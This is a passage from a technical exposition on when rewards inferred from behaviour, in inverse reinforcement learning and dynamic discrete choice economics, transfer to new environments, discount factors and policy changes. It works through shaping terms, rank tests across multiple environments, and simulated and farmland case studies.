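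Redistribution causes errors under changed dynamics even when every transition has been seen many times. The earlier action gives a reward of 10 or 0 with equal probability, depending on the next state, and the data would look the same if the two rewards were swapped. If the target environment raises the probability of the first outcome to 0.9, the average reward becomes 9 in one case and 1 in the other. With rewards of 130 and −120, which also average 5 under the original probabilities, the new average is 105.

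Fixing an action's average reward under P and under P∗ gives two linear equations in the rewards for the possible next states. If the two sets of probabilities differ, these equations have a solution for any two averages. So if an action's consequences have changed, an unrestricted r(s,a,s') allows that action to have any average reward in the target environment. Behaviour there is then also undetermined in any state where the agent has another action available.

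Changing the model of the agent doesn't help, because any agent that cares only about expected reward is indifferent to redistribution. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cover strictly optimal, soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational agents. They let the reward depend on the next state throughout, and report that this reveals structure in the ambiguity that doesn't appear in Ng and Russell's state-only analysis or in Cao and colleagues' analysis of r(s,a).

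Writing the reward as r(s,a) therefore makes a substantive assumption, that the reward depends only on the current state and action and not on what happens next. This is easy to defend for Lucas's firm, which pays for a machine when it buys it. The current tax credit is part of the state, and next year's credit does not change this year's bill. The assumption is harder to defend for a driver choosing a road, because much of the driver's reward depends on whether the road turns out to be jammed. The rest of this section accepts the assumption, but much of what is inferred from behaviour still fails to transfer.

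### A test that needs only transition probabilities

For a given P and γ, each φ gives a reward table of shaping terms, φ(s) − γPφ(s,a), and these tables form a linear space. The target environment has its own space, made up of the tables φ∗(s) − γ∗P∗φ∗(s,a). Every compatible reward predicts the same behaviour in the target environment if and only if the two spaces are the same.

The proof uses only what Cao and colleagues established. Rewards compatible with the observed behaviour differ by shaping terms of the observed environment. Adding such a term to a reward leaves the soft-optimal policy in the target environment unchanged exactly when it is also a shaping term there. In each environment, the set of shaping terms has one dimension per state, so if one set contains the other, the two are equal.

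The same test determines whether all value comparisons survive. If the difference in value between every two policies stays the same from every common starting state, the disputed part of the reward must give all policies the same value, φ∗(s), from each state s. Taking any action and then following any policy must also yield φ∗(s), so the disputed part equals φ∗(s) − γ∗P∗φ∗(s,a), a shaping term of the target environment. When this general test fails, a particular pair of policies can still pass the narrower check described earlier.

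Economists arrived at this test in a different form. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, derive conditions for almost any change to an agent's situation. They start from a reference action J, whose rewards are unknown, and express the rewards of every other action in terms of it. Let P_a be the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, and I the identity matrix. If the reference rewards change by some amount, the rewards of action a must change by

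A_a = (I − γP_a)(I − γP_J)⁻¹

times that amount to keep the observed behaviour the same.

In the two-state example, let "go to 1" be the reference action, and let its reward in state 1 rise by 1. For the agent to keep choosing both actions with equal probability at γ = 0.9, the reward for "go to 2" must rise by 1.9 in state 1 and by 0.9 in state 2. At γ = 0.5, it must rise by 1.5 and 0.5. The adjustments that preserve behaviour at one discount factor therefore change it at the other.

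Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues state in *Identification of Counterfactuals in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2015 working paper, revised 2017) that when transition probabilities change, the data determine the new behaviour if and only if A_a is unchanged for every action. They credit this result to Aguirregabiria and Suzuki and to Norets and Tang. The same condition applies when the discount factor changes. An analyst can check it from the transition probabilities before estimating any reward.

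When the discount factor changes, the condition fails in any problem where actions affect which state comes next. Suppose γ changes to γ∗ and P stays the same. Passing the test requires, for each φ, some φ∗ with φ − γP_aφ = φ∗ − γ∗P_aφ∗ for every action a. Define ψ = γ∗φ∗ − γφ. The equation for a single action b rearranges to (γ∗ − γ)φ = ψ − γ∗P_bψ, so a suitable choice of φ produces any ψ. Subtracting the equations for two actions a and b gives P_aψ = P_bψ. Since this must hold for every ψ, the two actions must have identical transition probabilities in every state.

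Changes in dynamics can pass the test, but only by a close coincidence between the old and new probabilities. One natural case changes both the dynamics and the discount factor. Suppose that every action in the two-state world fails half the time, leaving the agent where it is, and that γ rises from 0.9 to 18/19 (about 0.947). The higher γ makes the agent just patient enough to compensate for the slower transitions. Under reward B, the advantage of being in state 2 grows from 10 to 19 because the agent tends to stay there longer. Choosing "go to 2" from state 1 succeeds half the time, so its expected discounted gain is 18/19 × 0.5 × 19 = 9, which exactly offsets the charge. Every compatible reward again predicts that the agent chooses between its actions with equal probability.

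Observing behaviour in a second environment can shrink the set of compatible rewards before we consider questions about a third. The next section covers the corresponding test.

### Behaviour may transfer when welfare does not

A government that slows the two-state world down may also want to know whether the agent gains. Under reward A, the agent's soft value is zero before and after the change. Under reward B, the soft value of an agent in state 2 rises from 10 to 19. The analyst can therefore predict the agent's behaviour perfectly without knowing how much the change is worth to it.

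The reason is that a welfare gain compares two environments. Shaping raises the soft value by φ(s) in the observed environment and by φ∗(s) in the target, so the two shifts cancel only if φ∗ = φ. If the reward is unrestricted and only the dynamics change, the behaviour test can be passed with φ∗ = φ for every φ only if P∗ = P, which means the dynamics have not changed. Kalouptsidi and colleagues find more generally that determining behaviour is necessary but not sufficient for determining welfare. They measure welfare by the soft value, which counts the private shocks as payoffs.

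### Subsidies, percentages and missing options

Many policy questions involve a change in the payoffs or the available actions, but not in the dynamics or discount factor. The test also applies directly to these questions, by checking whether the compatible rewards still differ only by shaping after the change.

If the government adds a known amount to some rewards, the data determine the agent's new behaviour and its gain or loss, because adding the same amount to r and r' leaves their difference unchanged. Kalouptsidi and colleagues cite applications including a study by Keane and Wolpin of a hypothetical $2,000 college tuition subsidy, and work on subsidies for scrapping old cars.

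Compatible rewards also still produce the same behaviour when all rewards are multiplied by the same known factor, because a multiple of a shaping term is another shaping term. The gain is not determined, because the factor also multiplies the part of the value that differs between compatible rewards.

The data may not determine the effect of a percentage change in the reward of one action, because the size of the change depends on the reward's original level. A 10 per cent cut in entry costs saves a firm 0.9 if the cost is 9 and 11.35 if it is 113.5, and the data may fit both costs. According to Kalouptsidi and colleagues, even Rust's 1987 study has this problem. Rust inferred costs from a manager's decisions about when to replace bus engines, then varied the replacement cost to trace out a demand curve for engines. Without further restrictions on the reward, the data do not determine that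 curve.

The working paper also covers payoff changes that make each new reward a weighted sum of the old rewards plus a known amount. It proves that the only ones that are safe whatever the transition probabilities are adding known amounts, multiplying every reward by the same factor, and adding the same constant to every reward. Any other change has to be checked against the transition probabilities in the data.

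Economists often ask how one group would behave with another group's payoffs, for example how firms in one market would behave if they faced another market's entry costs. Each group's reward has its own undetermined φ, so the swap generally mixes two unrelated unknowns. The answer is determinate if the payoffs of all actions are swapped and A_a is the same for both groups, as it is when they face the same transition probabilities. It is never determinate if the payoffs of only some actions are swapped.

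As the previous section explained, removing an action is safe as long as the consequences of the other actions stay the same. Often some states disappear along with the action. For example, if the state records last period's choice, banning an action also removes the state of having just taken it. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that behaviour remains determined in this case if the rest of the state evolves regardless of what the agent does. The remaining actions never led to the removed states, so shaping still works among the states that are left.

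Adding an action is safe if it is a mixture of existing ones. Suppose the new action's reward in every state is the average of the rewards for "go to 1" and "go to 2", and it leads to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. Its shaping term is then the average of the other two, which is also a shaping term. Adding an action whose rewards and transitions are not such a mixture may not be safe.

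### When the change affects something the agent cannot control

Applied economists routinely predict responses to new dynamics, such as more volatile demand. Many of these predictions are still valid, even though the general result seems to rule them out, because the economists also restrict the reward.

Split the state into a part k that the agent's actions affect, such as whether the firm is already in the market, and an exogenous part w, such as demand. Each part evolves separately, with w ignoring both k and the action. Suppose the reward has the form

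θ₀(a,k) + Z(a,w) θ₁(a,k),

where Z is something the analyst can measure, such as revenue. The coefficients θ₁ say how much the agent cares about Z, and θ₀ collects the fixed costs of each action. If w takes at least three values and shifts expected returns enough, the data determine θ₁. They leave θ₀ open.

Two compatible rewards of this form can therefore differ only in θ₀, which does not involve w. The φ that separates them depends only on k, and its shaping terms contain only the transition probabilities of k, so changing the dynamics of w does not affect them. Kalouptsidi and colleagues conclude that the data then determine both the agent's new behaviour and how much the agent gains or loses. They say this result applies to studies including Hendel and Nevo's work on shoppers' long-run response to prices and Collard-Wexler's on demand swings in the concrete industry. A change in the dynamics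 of k still has to pass the original test, applied to k alone.

The result depends on the assumed form being correct. If the cost of entering a market depends on demand in a way that Z does not capture, φ can also depend on demand, and the result no longer holds.

### How far wrong an entry subsidy can go

To see how large these errors can get, Kalouptsidi and colleagues simulated a monopolist that decides each period whether to be active in a market. Demand is high, medium or low. The firm pays 9 to enter, pays a fixed cost while it stays, and collects a scrap value of 10 when it leaves. The analyst knows the firm's choice probabilities, its variable profits and how demand evolves, but cannot separately determine the entry cost, fixed cost and scrap value. Economists usually deal with this by setting one of the three to zero.

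Setting the scrap value to zero makes the estimated entry cost −0.5, so the firm appears to be paid for entering. Setting the fixed cost to zero raises the estimated entry cost to 113.5 and the scrap value to 120. With a discount factor of 0.95, these two results come from shaping the true rewards with a φ of −10 and 110, respectively, for firms already in the market and zero for firms outside it. All three sets of rewards produce the same choices before any policy change.

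| Change and outcome | Before | True costs | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry subsidy of a known amount: chance of entering at low demand | 73.0% | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Entry cost cut by 10%: chance of entering at low demand | 73.0% | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |
| Entry cost cut by 10%: chance of staying at medium demand | 80.9% | 69.6% | 81.4% | 0.4% |
| Entry cost cut by 10%: gain to a firm outside at high demand | – | 5.4 | −0.3 | 88.3 |
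| New demand process: chance of entering at low demand | 73.0% | 87.0% | 87.0% | 87.0% |
| Entry cost of a second market: chance of entering at low demand | 73.0% | 91.4% | 81.7% | 100.0% |

A subsidy makes a real firm enter more readily and also leave more readily, since coming back is cheaper. If the scrap value is set to zero, the 10 per cent cut shrinks an imaginary payment of 0.5, so it acts as a tiny tax. If the fixed cost is set to zero, the cut becomes a subsidy of 11.35 on each entry. The firm then profits from entering and leaving repeatedly, and almost never stays when demand is medium. In the simulation, setting a value to zero, a conventional and apparently harmless choice, can reverse the sign of the prediction or inflate the gain sixteenfold.

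The known subsidy and the new demand process give identical answers in all three columns, as the theory requires. An analyst who cared only about those two questions would get the same answers even after choosing the wrong zero point for the reward.

### Crops, fallow land and a fertiliser tax

After the simulation, where the true costs are known, Kalouptsidi and colleagues studied real American farmland, using satellite records of land use for 515 counties from 2010 to 2013 and over a longer period for 132 of them. Each year a field's owner decides whether to plant crops. The reward depends on crop returns and on how long the field has been out of crops, since neglected land is costly to clear but a year's rest may restore the soil.

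An earlier study by Scott fixed the reward by assuming that leaving land out of crops costs nothing, however long it has been idle. Kalouptsidi and colleagues estimated the model under that assumption, then estimated it again using land sale prices instead. If the price of a field reflects its value to the owner, prices can be used to infer v(s), which choices alone do not determine. Using the sale prices, they rejected Scott's assumption.

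The two versions give different estimates of how a fallow year affects the cost of planting. With Scott's zeros, planting costs about $722 an acre on land that had crops last year and $2,584 on land that rested for a year, so rest appears to make planting far more expensive, which is hard to believe. With land prices, the figures are $1,229 and $1,119, so a year's rest saves about $110 an acre.

They then put two questions to both versions. The long-run response of cropland to a lasting rise in crop returns came out the same, with an elasticity of 0.57. This is the kind of question that the previous result protects, because it changes only the measured part of the reward. The other question concerned a rise in the cost of replanting, set at 10 per cent of the benefit of a fallow year, to imitate a tax on fertiliser. The version with land prices predicts a 16 per cent fall in cropland. The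 version with Scott's zeros predicts a 32 per cent rise, because it treats the benefit of rest as negative and so turns the tax into a subsidy. (The formula printed in the working paper has the opposite sign from this description, but the reported results and the accompanying explanation fit the description.)

The contrast is good evidence that the choice of zeros matters in practice. It is weaker evidence about fertiliser, because the $110 saving is the difference between two estimates with wide, overlapping ranges of uncertainty, and using land prices requires further assumptions about how the land market works. The authors' 2021 article retains the qualitative finding that the two versions agree on the elasticity but predict opposite responses to the tax.

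### Which answers transfer

The table below assumes one observed environment, a known discount factor and a soft-optimal agent, with a reward of the form r(s,a) unless stated otherwise. "Yes" means every compatible reward gives the same answer. Value comparisons are between two given policies starting from the same state in the target environment. The last column covers the agent's own gain or loss in soft value from the change. The table omits levels of value because they can never be determined from the data.

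| Change | Value comparison | New behaviour | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known amounts added to rewards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All rewards multiplied by one known factor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Percentage change in one action's reward | Generally no | Generally no | Generally no |
| Action removed, with other actions' consequences unchanged | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Action added that is a fixed mixture of existing ones | Yes | Yes | Yes |
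| New discount factor | No, unless the pair passes its own check | No, if actions affect the next state | No |
| New dynamics | Only if the shaping terms match or the pair passes its own check | Only if the shaping terms match | No |
| New dynamics, with an unrestricted r(s,a,s') | Only if neither policy takes an affected action, or in special cases | No, if an affected state offers a choice | No |
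| New dynamics for an exogenous variable, with a reward of the separable form above | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Process stops after T steps | Up to an error that shrinks with γᵀ | Differs mainly near the end | Up to an error that shrinks with γᵀ |

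## Recovering the reward from several environments or discount factors

One observed policy determines the reward only up to one free number per state. Observing a second agent with the same reward can remove nearly all of this freedom if its actions have different consequences or it discounts the future differently. The second agent may be the first one at another time. For example, a firm that invests under one tax credit and later under another supplies two policies, if its reward stayed the same and it had time to adapt.

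### Two expressions for one reward

Suppose agent 1 acts under dynamics P₁ and discount factor γ₁, and agent 2 under P₂ and γ₂. The formula for compatible rewards applies to each of them, with its own soft value function:

r(s,a) = λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁P₁v₁(s,a)

r(s,a) = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂P₂v₂(s,a)

As before, Pv(s,a) is the average of v over the next state. Both lines describe the same reward, so subtracting one from the other removes it:

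[v₁(s) − γ₁P₁v₁(s,a)] − [v₂(s) − γ₂P₂v₂(s,a)] = λ log( π₂(a|s) / π₁(a|s) ).

The analyst can observe the right-hand side. With n states and k actions, there are nk linear equations in 2n unknowns, the values of v₁ and v₂. If the equations determine v₁, the first formula gives the reward.

At γ = 0.9, the two-state agent chooses "go to 1" and "go to 2" with equal probability, and rewards A and B both fit this behaviour. Suppose a second agent in the same world has γ = 0.5 and chooses "go to 1" 98.2 per cent of the time from either state.

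The first step is to compare the same action across states. "Go to 1" leads to the same place from both states, so the change in its log-probability from state 1 to state 2 equals the change in its immediate reward minus (v(2) − v(1)). Each agent behaves identically in the two states, so that change in log-probability is zero, and v(2) − v(1) equals the change in immediate reward. The agents share a reward, so v(2) − v(1) is the same number, Δ, for both.

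Next compare the two actions within a state. The log-odds of "go to 1" are d − γΔ, where d is how much more that action pays immediately. They are 0 for the patient agent and 4 for the impatient one, so

d − 0.9Δ = 0 and d − 0.5Δ = 4.

The solution is Δ = 10 and d = 9, as in reward B. If the impatient agent had also chosen at random, the solution would have been Δ = 0, as in reward A. As always, the overall level of the reward remains unknown.

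### When two agents are enough

If two rewards both fit both agents, their difference must be a shaping term in the first environment and also in the second. A constant always qualifies. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if nothing else does. Formally, whenever two functions w₁ and w₂ of the state satisfy

w₁(s) − γ₁P₁w₁(s,a) = w₂(s) − γ₂P₂w₂(s,a) for every state and action,

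at least one of them must be constant (and then the other is too). Their second theorem says that two policies from a value-distinguishing pair determine the reward up to a constant, unless no single reward fits both.

The definition is awkward to check because it refers to all possible functions. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with a calculation. For each action a, they place the matrix I − γ₁P₁ₐ beside I − γ₂P₂ₐ, where P₁ₐ and P₂ₐ hold that action's transition probabilities in the two environments. Stacking these blocks for all actions gives a matrix with nk rows and 2n columns. The two policies determine the reward up to a constant if and only if this matrix's rank, the number of linearly independent rows, is 2n − 1. They prove that this is equivalent to the value-distinguishing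 condition.

For the two-state agents, with discount factors 0.9 and 0.5, the table is:

| State and action | Agent 1, state 1 | Agent 1, state 2 | Agent 2, state 1 | Agent 2, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, go to 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2, go to 1 | −0.9 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 1, go to 2 | 1 | −0.9 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 2, go to 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The first and last rows have the same sum as the middle two, so one row is redundant and the rank is 3, which equals the required 2 × 2 − 1. When the rank is below 2n − 1, the number of free parameters left in the reward, including the constant, is 2n minus the rank.

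Two environments can look quite different and still not be enough to recover the reward. In the previous section's slowed-down version of the two-state world, every action fails half the time and γ is 18/19. This version has the same shaping terms as the original, so the rank is 2, and watching an agent there adds no information about the reward. If instead γ stays at 0.9 and only "go to 2" fails half the time, the rank is 3 and the analyst recovers the reward.

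With a third agent, the table gains another n columns and another nk rows, and the rank needed is 3n − 1.

The answer can be imprecise even when the test is passed. In the example, Δ is the difference between the two agents' log-odds divided by the difference between their discount factors. An error of 0.1 in the log-odds changes Δ by 0.25 when the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5, but by 10 when they are 0.9 and 0.89. Cao and colleagues therefore recommend checking how sensitive the solution is to small errors. Errors in the estimated dynamics can also make the computed rank misleading, a problem discussed in the later section on estimation.

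### Changing only the discount factor

When both agents face the same dynamics P, the test is simpler. Rolland and colleagues fix one action, subtract each of the other actions' transition matrices from its own, and stack the differences. The reward is identified up to a constant if and only if this stack has rank n − 1, meaning that only constant functions of the state have the same expected next value under every action.

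To see why, rearrange the equation in the value-distinguishing condition, with P₁ = P₂ = P:

w₁(s) − w₂(s) = P(γ₁w₁ − γ₂w₂)(s,a).

The left-hand side does not depend on the action, so γ₁w₁ − γ₂w₂ has the same expected next value under every action. If only constant functions have this property, then γ₁w₁ − γ₂w₂ is constant, and by the equation so is w₁ − w₂. Because the discount factors differ, w₁ and w₂ are then both constant.

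The result is easier to see when one agent has γ = 0, because its choices directly reveal the differences in immediate reward. Once these are known, a patient agent's choices in the same states show what future reward it expects. With less extreme discount factors, each agent weighs immediate and future reward in different proportions, and solving the equations separates the two.

Cao and colleagues also study a problem with a continuous state, where actions shift the state linearly, the noise is Gaussian and the reward is quadratic. One agent's behaviour restricts the reward's unknown coefficients to lines, and any point on each line fits that behaviour. A second agent gives another set of lines, and each crosses its counterpart in the first set at a single point unless the two are parallel. Changing the discount factor changes the lines' direction whenever the action affects the average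 next state, so any two different discount factors are enough to determine the coefficients.

They tested the discrete version on a randomly generated problem with 10 states and 5 actions. Starting from six random guesses, they searched for a reward and value function that reproduced the policy of an agent with γ = 0.95. The fitted policies matched the true one to within about one part in ten thousand, but the fitted rewards were wrong. More data would not have helped, because the search already used the exact policy and dynamics. When they added the policy of an agent with γ = 0.25 and repeated the search from the same starting points, every run recovered the reward up to a constant, with some numerical error that was about a tenth as large as the error with one agent.

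Cao and colleagues did not check whether their problem was value-distinguishing. Rolland and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 18 states and 5 actions, where full recovery requires a rank of 35, and found that rank in all 100 random draws. This is encouraging but not very surprising, because random transition matrices have none of the regularities that make the test fail.

Their second experiment used a more structured environment, a grid of 100 squares on which an agent moves up, down, left or right. With probability α, the agent lands on a random neighbouring square instead. It stays where it is if a move would take it off the grid. The reward is a value that depends on the square, minus 30 for moving right, 20 for down, 10 for left and 0 for up. Two agents with α = 0.4 and α = 0.2, both at γ = 0.9, were enough to recover the reward up to a constant, as were two agents with the same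 α and different discount factors.

### Predicting a third environment without the full reward

An analyst who only wants to predict behaviour in one target environment may not need the full reward. The rewards that fit both agents can differ, as long as the differences don't change the predicted behaviour in that environment.

Rolland and colleagues turn this into a test in their Theorem 11. The test compares the rank of the table for the two observed agents with the rank of a larger table that also includes an agent in the target environment. Every reward that fits the two observed agents gives optimal behaviour in the target environment if and only if the larger table's rank exceeds the smaller one's by exactly n.

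This is because two agents leave 2n − rank free numbers, and adding a third in the target environment leaves 3n − rank. If the third agent raises the rank by n, the two counts are equal, so observing it would not rule out any reward that the first two allow. All those rewards must therefore agree on the agent's policy in the target. If the rank rises by more than n, some reward that fits both observed agents gives the wrong policy there. The analyst can run this test before observing anyone in the target, because it uses only transition probabilities and discount factors.

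This generalises the previous section's test, in which the analyst had observed one environment. The remaining rewards must differ from one another only by shaping terms of the target environment. If they do, value comparisons transfer along with behaviour, as before, but the agent's gain or loss from the change may not.

Rolland and colleagues show that observing two agents with different discount factors in one environment is enough to predict how a third would behave there with any other discount factor, provided some action commutes with all the others. Two actions commute if taking them in either order gives the same probabilities of ending up in each state. An action that leaves the state unchanged commutes with every other action, so the prediction is always possible when the agent can stay put, even if the observed behaviour does not determine the reward.

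Without such an action, the prediction can fail. Rolland and colleagues give an example with three states and two actions. Both actions give the same chance of moving to state 3, which is 0.3 from state 1, 0.2 from state 2 and 0.5 from state 3, but they give different chances of moving to states 1 and 2. The agent therefore cannot affect whether it reaches state 3 on the next step, but it can affect whether it does so on the step after, by making state 1 or state 2 more likely first. Observing behaviour under two discount factors leaves one free number in the reward besides the constant. Observing it under a third would remove that number, so the first two do not determine how an agent with the third would behave.

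### What no number of agents can reveal

Rolland and colleagues prove that the analyst cannot recover the reward, however many agents are available, whenever the state includes an exogenous variable, one whose next value depends only on its current value. This holds even if the variable affects everything else and behaves differently in each environment.

Suppose a farmer receives a bonus in every rainy year, whatever she plants. She cannot influence the rain, so her expected bonus is the same under every policy and does not affect her decisions. This is true in wet and dry climates and for patient and impatient farmers, so observing them all still cannot reveal the bonus. If an exogenous variable has m possible values, behaviour leaves at least m free parameters in the reward, one for each value.

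An exogenous variable may be hard to notice. If the 100-square grid wrapped around at its edges, an agent leaving on the right would come back on the left. With the squares coloured like a chessboard, every move, including a random one, would then take the agent to a square of the other colour. The colour would alternate whatever the agent did, so a bonus for standing on white squares would never affect its behaviour. The real grid avoids this problem only because an agent that tries to move past the edge stays on the same square, and so on the same colour.

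For the same reason, the missing information is often harmless. A bonus that cannot affect behaviour in the observed environments cannot affect it in the target either, as long as the variable is exogenous there too. The bonus would matter if the farmer could move to a rainier county. It also matters for welfare, because whether farmers gain from a wetter climate depends on it. Such welfare questions had a definite answer under the separable reward in the previous section because its form excluded an unmeasured bonus.

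Rolland and colleagues tested this on a windy version of the grid. The state includes one of four wind directions, which makes 400 states, and the wind pushes the agent one square after each move. The wind direction is redrawn at random at every step, with different probabilities in each environment. Adding agents narrowed down the reward until the fifth, which gave no further improvement. Four agents still did not identify the reward, but they were enough to predict behaviour under any other distribution of winds. A policy trained on the recovered reward matched the optimal policy under a wind distribution that none of the four had faced.

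Rolland and colleagues conjecture, with good reason, that the number four comes from the number of wind directions. The agent does not know the next wind when it moves, so its choice depends on the average value of the next square, weighted by the probabilities of the four winds. Each agent reveals how one such average varies across squares. Any set of weights on four winds is a combination of four sufficiently different sets, so a fifth agent's average follows from the first four.

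Lucas's firm is in a similar position. It cannot influence the tax credit, which is either on or off. Its investment depends on an average of what its capital will be worth next year with and without the credit, weighted by the probability of each. Observing the firm under two regimes with different probabilities of the credit shows how both values change with its capital, and a third regime changes only the weights. So if the firm can adjust its capital freely and its reward has the form r(s,a), an analyst who has watched it under two regimes can predict its investment under a third, even though the reward remains partly unknown.

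The other economic example in Rolland and colleagues' paper is a simulated investment model with 400 states, made up of 20 levels of capital and 20 levels of productivity. The firm chooses how much to invest, and its productivity drifts regardless of that choice. They observed two firms that differed only in how volatile productivity was, with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04 for its random shocks. Full recovery needs a rank of 799, but the actual rank was 552. That leaves 248 free numbers, compared with 400 for a single firm. Exogenous productivity accounts for at least 20 of these, and the rest remain because the two environments are so similar. Even so, the transfer test passed for a third firm with a standard deviation of 0.6, and the recovered reward gave the right policy for that firm.

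They then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of the firm's output, its capital after depreciation, and its investment, all of which accountants can measure. This adds three unknown weights to the equations. No combination of these features is constant, so a rank of 2n + 3 = 803 would determine the reward exactly, including its level. If some combination were constant, the reward could at best be recovered up to a constant, and the required rank would be 2n + 2. The rank was 803, and the calculation recovered the true weights of 1, 1 and −1. The simulated reward did have the assumed form, but with real firms the accuracy of the result would depend on how well the chosen features describe the reward.

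### Choosing which environments to watch

All these results assume that the agents are soft-optimal. Rolland and colleagues show that the rank test still works if another strongly convex function replaces the entropy term, but it does not work for an agent that always takes the best action. Such an agent's behaviour reveals less about its reward, so two environments generally leave a wide range of rewards possible. An analyst who can choose the environments can narrow that range quickly.

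*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) considers an experimenter who can set any transition probabilities, and an agent whose reward depends only on the state. The experimenter can learn the reward in two stages, except for its scale and overall level, which no experiment can reveal.

The first stage is a knockout tournament to find the state with the highest reward. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in its current state for good or switch to the other. Its choice shows which of the two has the higher reward. One environment can test all the pairs at once, which eliminates half the candidates. A second tournament finds the worst state. In the second stage, the agent chooses, in each remaining state, between staying there and taking a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α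 or the best with probability 1 − α. If the agent gambles, the state's reward is no higher than the gamble's average. The experimenter then adjusts α and tests all the states at once again, halving the range of possible rewards each time.

The number of environments needed grows only logarithmically with the ratio of the number of states to the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 1 per cent of the range between the best and worst rewards, about 21 environments are enough, with seven for each of the two tournaments and seven for the gambles.

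Real experimenters rarely have this much control. When only a limited set of environments is available, Amin and Singh propose choosing the one that is guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of rewards, then repeating the calculation after each observation. They prove that this needs only a logarithmic factor more environments than the best possible plan. In their simulations, the experimenter builds walls in a 10 × 10 maze where one square is worth 10, five are worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing. With a single maze and a standard rule for choosing among the rewards that fit the agent's behaviour, the largest error was above 5 even in the best of 100 random mazes. An agent that always heads for the square worth 10 reveals nothing about the squares worth 1 unless a wall makes the more valuable square hard to reach.

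Reducing the volume of possible rewards can waste effort on states that no sensible policy would visit. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) instead look for the environment where uncertainty about the reward would cause the greatest loss. A policy's loss is how far its value falls short of the best possible under the true reward. The analyst keeps a probability distribution over rewards and finds the policy with the lowest expected loss in each candidate environment. The next demonstration takes place in the environment where this lowest expected loss is greatest. This avoids unsolvable mazes, where every policy does equally badly and so the loss is close to zero. If the lowest expected loss is zero in every candidate environment, the average of the remaining rewards gives an optimal policy in each of them.

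In a maze with three goals and several strips of lava, this method located all three goals and most of the lava after three rounds of two demonstrations each. Repeating the demonstrations in one maze revealed only the nearest goal. Demonstrations in random mazes also failed to reveal some of the goals, and some of those mazes were impossible to solve.

In a larger test, the researchers used a continuous maze and three simulated robots, varying the robots' bodies and the gravity. They gave each method 50 demonstrations. They then trained a new policy on each learned reward in ten environments without demonstrations, and scored it on a scale where random behaviour gets 0 and the expert gets 100. The table shows the average scores and their standard errors, with behaviour cloning in the last row.

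| Demonstrations | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In environments chosen by the method | 71 ± 2 | 52 ± 4 | 35 ± 13 | 69 ± 12 |
| In random environments | 53 ± 12 | 56 ± 4 | 40 ± 11 | 53 ± 5 |
| In one environment | 52 ± 7 | 34 ± 4 | 16 ± 7 | 44 ± 8 |
| In one environment, copying only | 22 ± 0 | −6 ± 1 | −14 ± 1 | 130 ± 1 |

In all four of Kleine Buening and colleagues' tasks, observing the expert in several environments gave better results on average than observing it in one, although random environments barely did so in the maze. The advantage of actively chosen environments over random ones is less certain, because the chosen ones did worse on two tasks and the difference on the other two is less than two standard errors. The scores therefore don't fully support the paper's conclusion that choosing environments actively makes the learned rewards significantly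 more robust. In the maze, additional demonstrations in a single environment brought no significant improvement, as the theory predicts when the problem is identification rather than a shortage of data. Copying the expert worked best in Swimmer, so the reward isn't always needed.

### When the agents do not share a reward

The method equates two expressions for r(s,a), so it assumes that both agents have the same reward. If the agents are different people, they may want different things. Even the same agent may have a different r(s,a) in each environment if its payoff depends on the state it reaches, because r(s,a) is then an average that changes with the transition probabilities.

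The two-state agent shows how misleading the result can be. Suppose its true reward is the version of B that subtracts 9 on arrival in state 2. The analyst watches it at γ = 0.9 in the original world and in one where "go to 2" lands in state 1 half the time. As the previous section showed, it chooses each action half the time in both. The rank is 3, so under the assumption of a shared r(s,a) the only solution, up to a constant, is reward A, which fits both policies perfectly. But the average reward for choosing "go to 2" in state 1 was −9.693 in the first world and −5.193 in the second, so the two sides of the analyst's equation were not equal. If γ now falls to 0.5 in the original world, reward A implies that the agent will go to state 1 half the time, but it will actually do so 98.2 per cent of the time.

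With 18 states and 5 actions, there are 90 equations with a rank of 35, so the data must satisfy 55 restrictions if the agents share a reward. If no solution fits, something is wrong with the model. A good fit is weaker evidence that the model is right, because a model with a false assumption can also fit the data, as it did here.

This problem does not arise when the agents differ only in their discount factors. They share the same dynamics, so the averages are the same too, and the recovered r(s,a) is valid for any question about those dynamics. It may still give wrong answers if the dynamics change.

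## Recovering the reward by restricting its form

An analyst who can watch only one agent in one environment can also narrow down the reward by assuming something about its form. The previous section did this for a firm whose reward was a weighted sum of accounting quantities. Weaker assumptions are more common: that the reward depends only on the state, that it stays constant as a deadline approaches, or that one action has a known payoff in every state. In each case the analyst solves for the same n unknown numbers, the soft values v(s), from which the formula for compatible rewards gives the reward. The observed behaviour can contradict the first two assumptions but not the third.

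### Rewards that depend only on the state

A state-only reward suits an agent that cares where it is and can act for free. If every action in a state pays the same, the formula for compatible rewards must give the same number for all of them. Equating the expressions for an action a and a reference action a₀ removes v(s) and leaves

λ log( π(a|s) / π(a₀|s) ) = γ Σ [ P(s'|s,a) − P(s'|s,a₀) ] v(s').

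So the agent can prefer one action to another only because of where the actions lead. Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward fits the observed policy if and only if some v solves this equation for every state and action. There are n(k − 1) equations and only n unknowns, one of which is an overall constant, so most policies don't fit any state-only reward. With 10 states and 5 actions, a policy must satisfy at least 31 restrictions.

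If the reward depends only on the state, the log-odds of "go to 1" in the two-state world must equal 0.9 × (v(1) − v(2)) in both states. An agent that goes to state 1 with probability 0.73 from state 1 and 0.5 from state 2 has different log-odds in the two states, so its reward can't depend only on the state. The reward might include a penalty for moving, for example.

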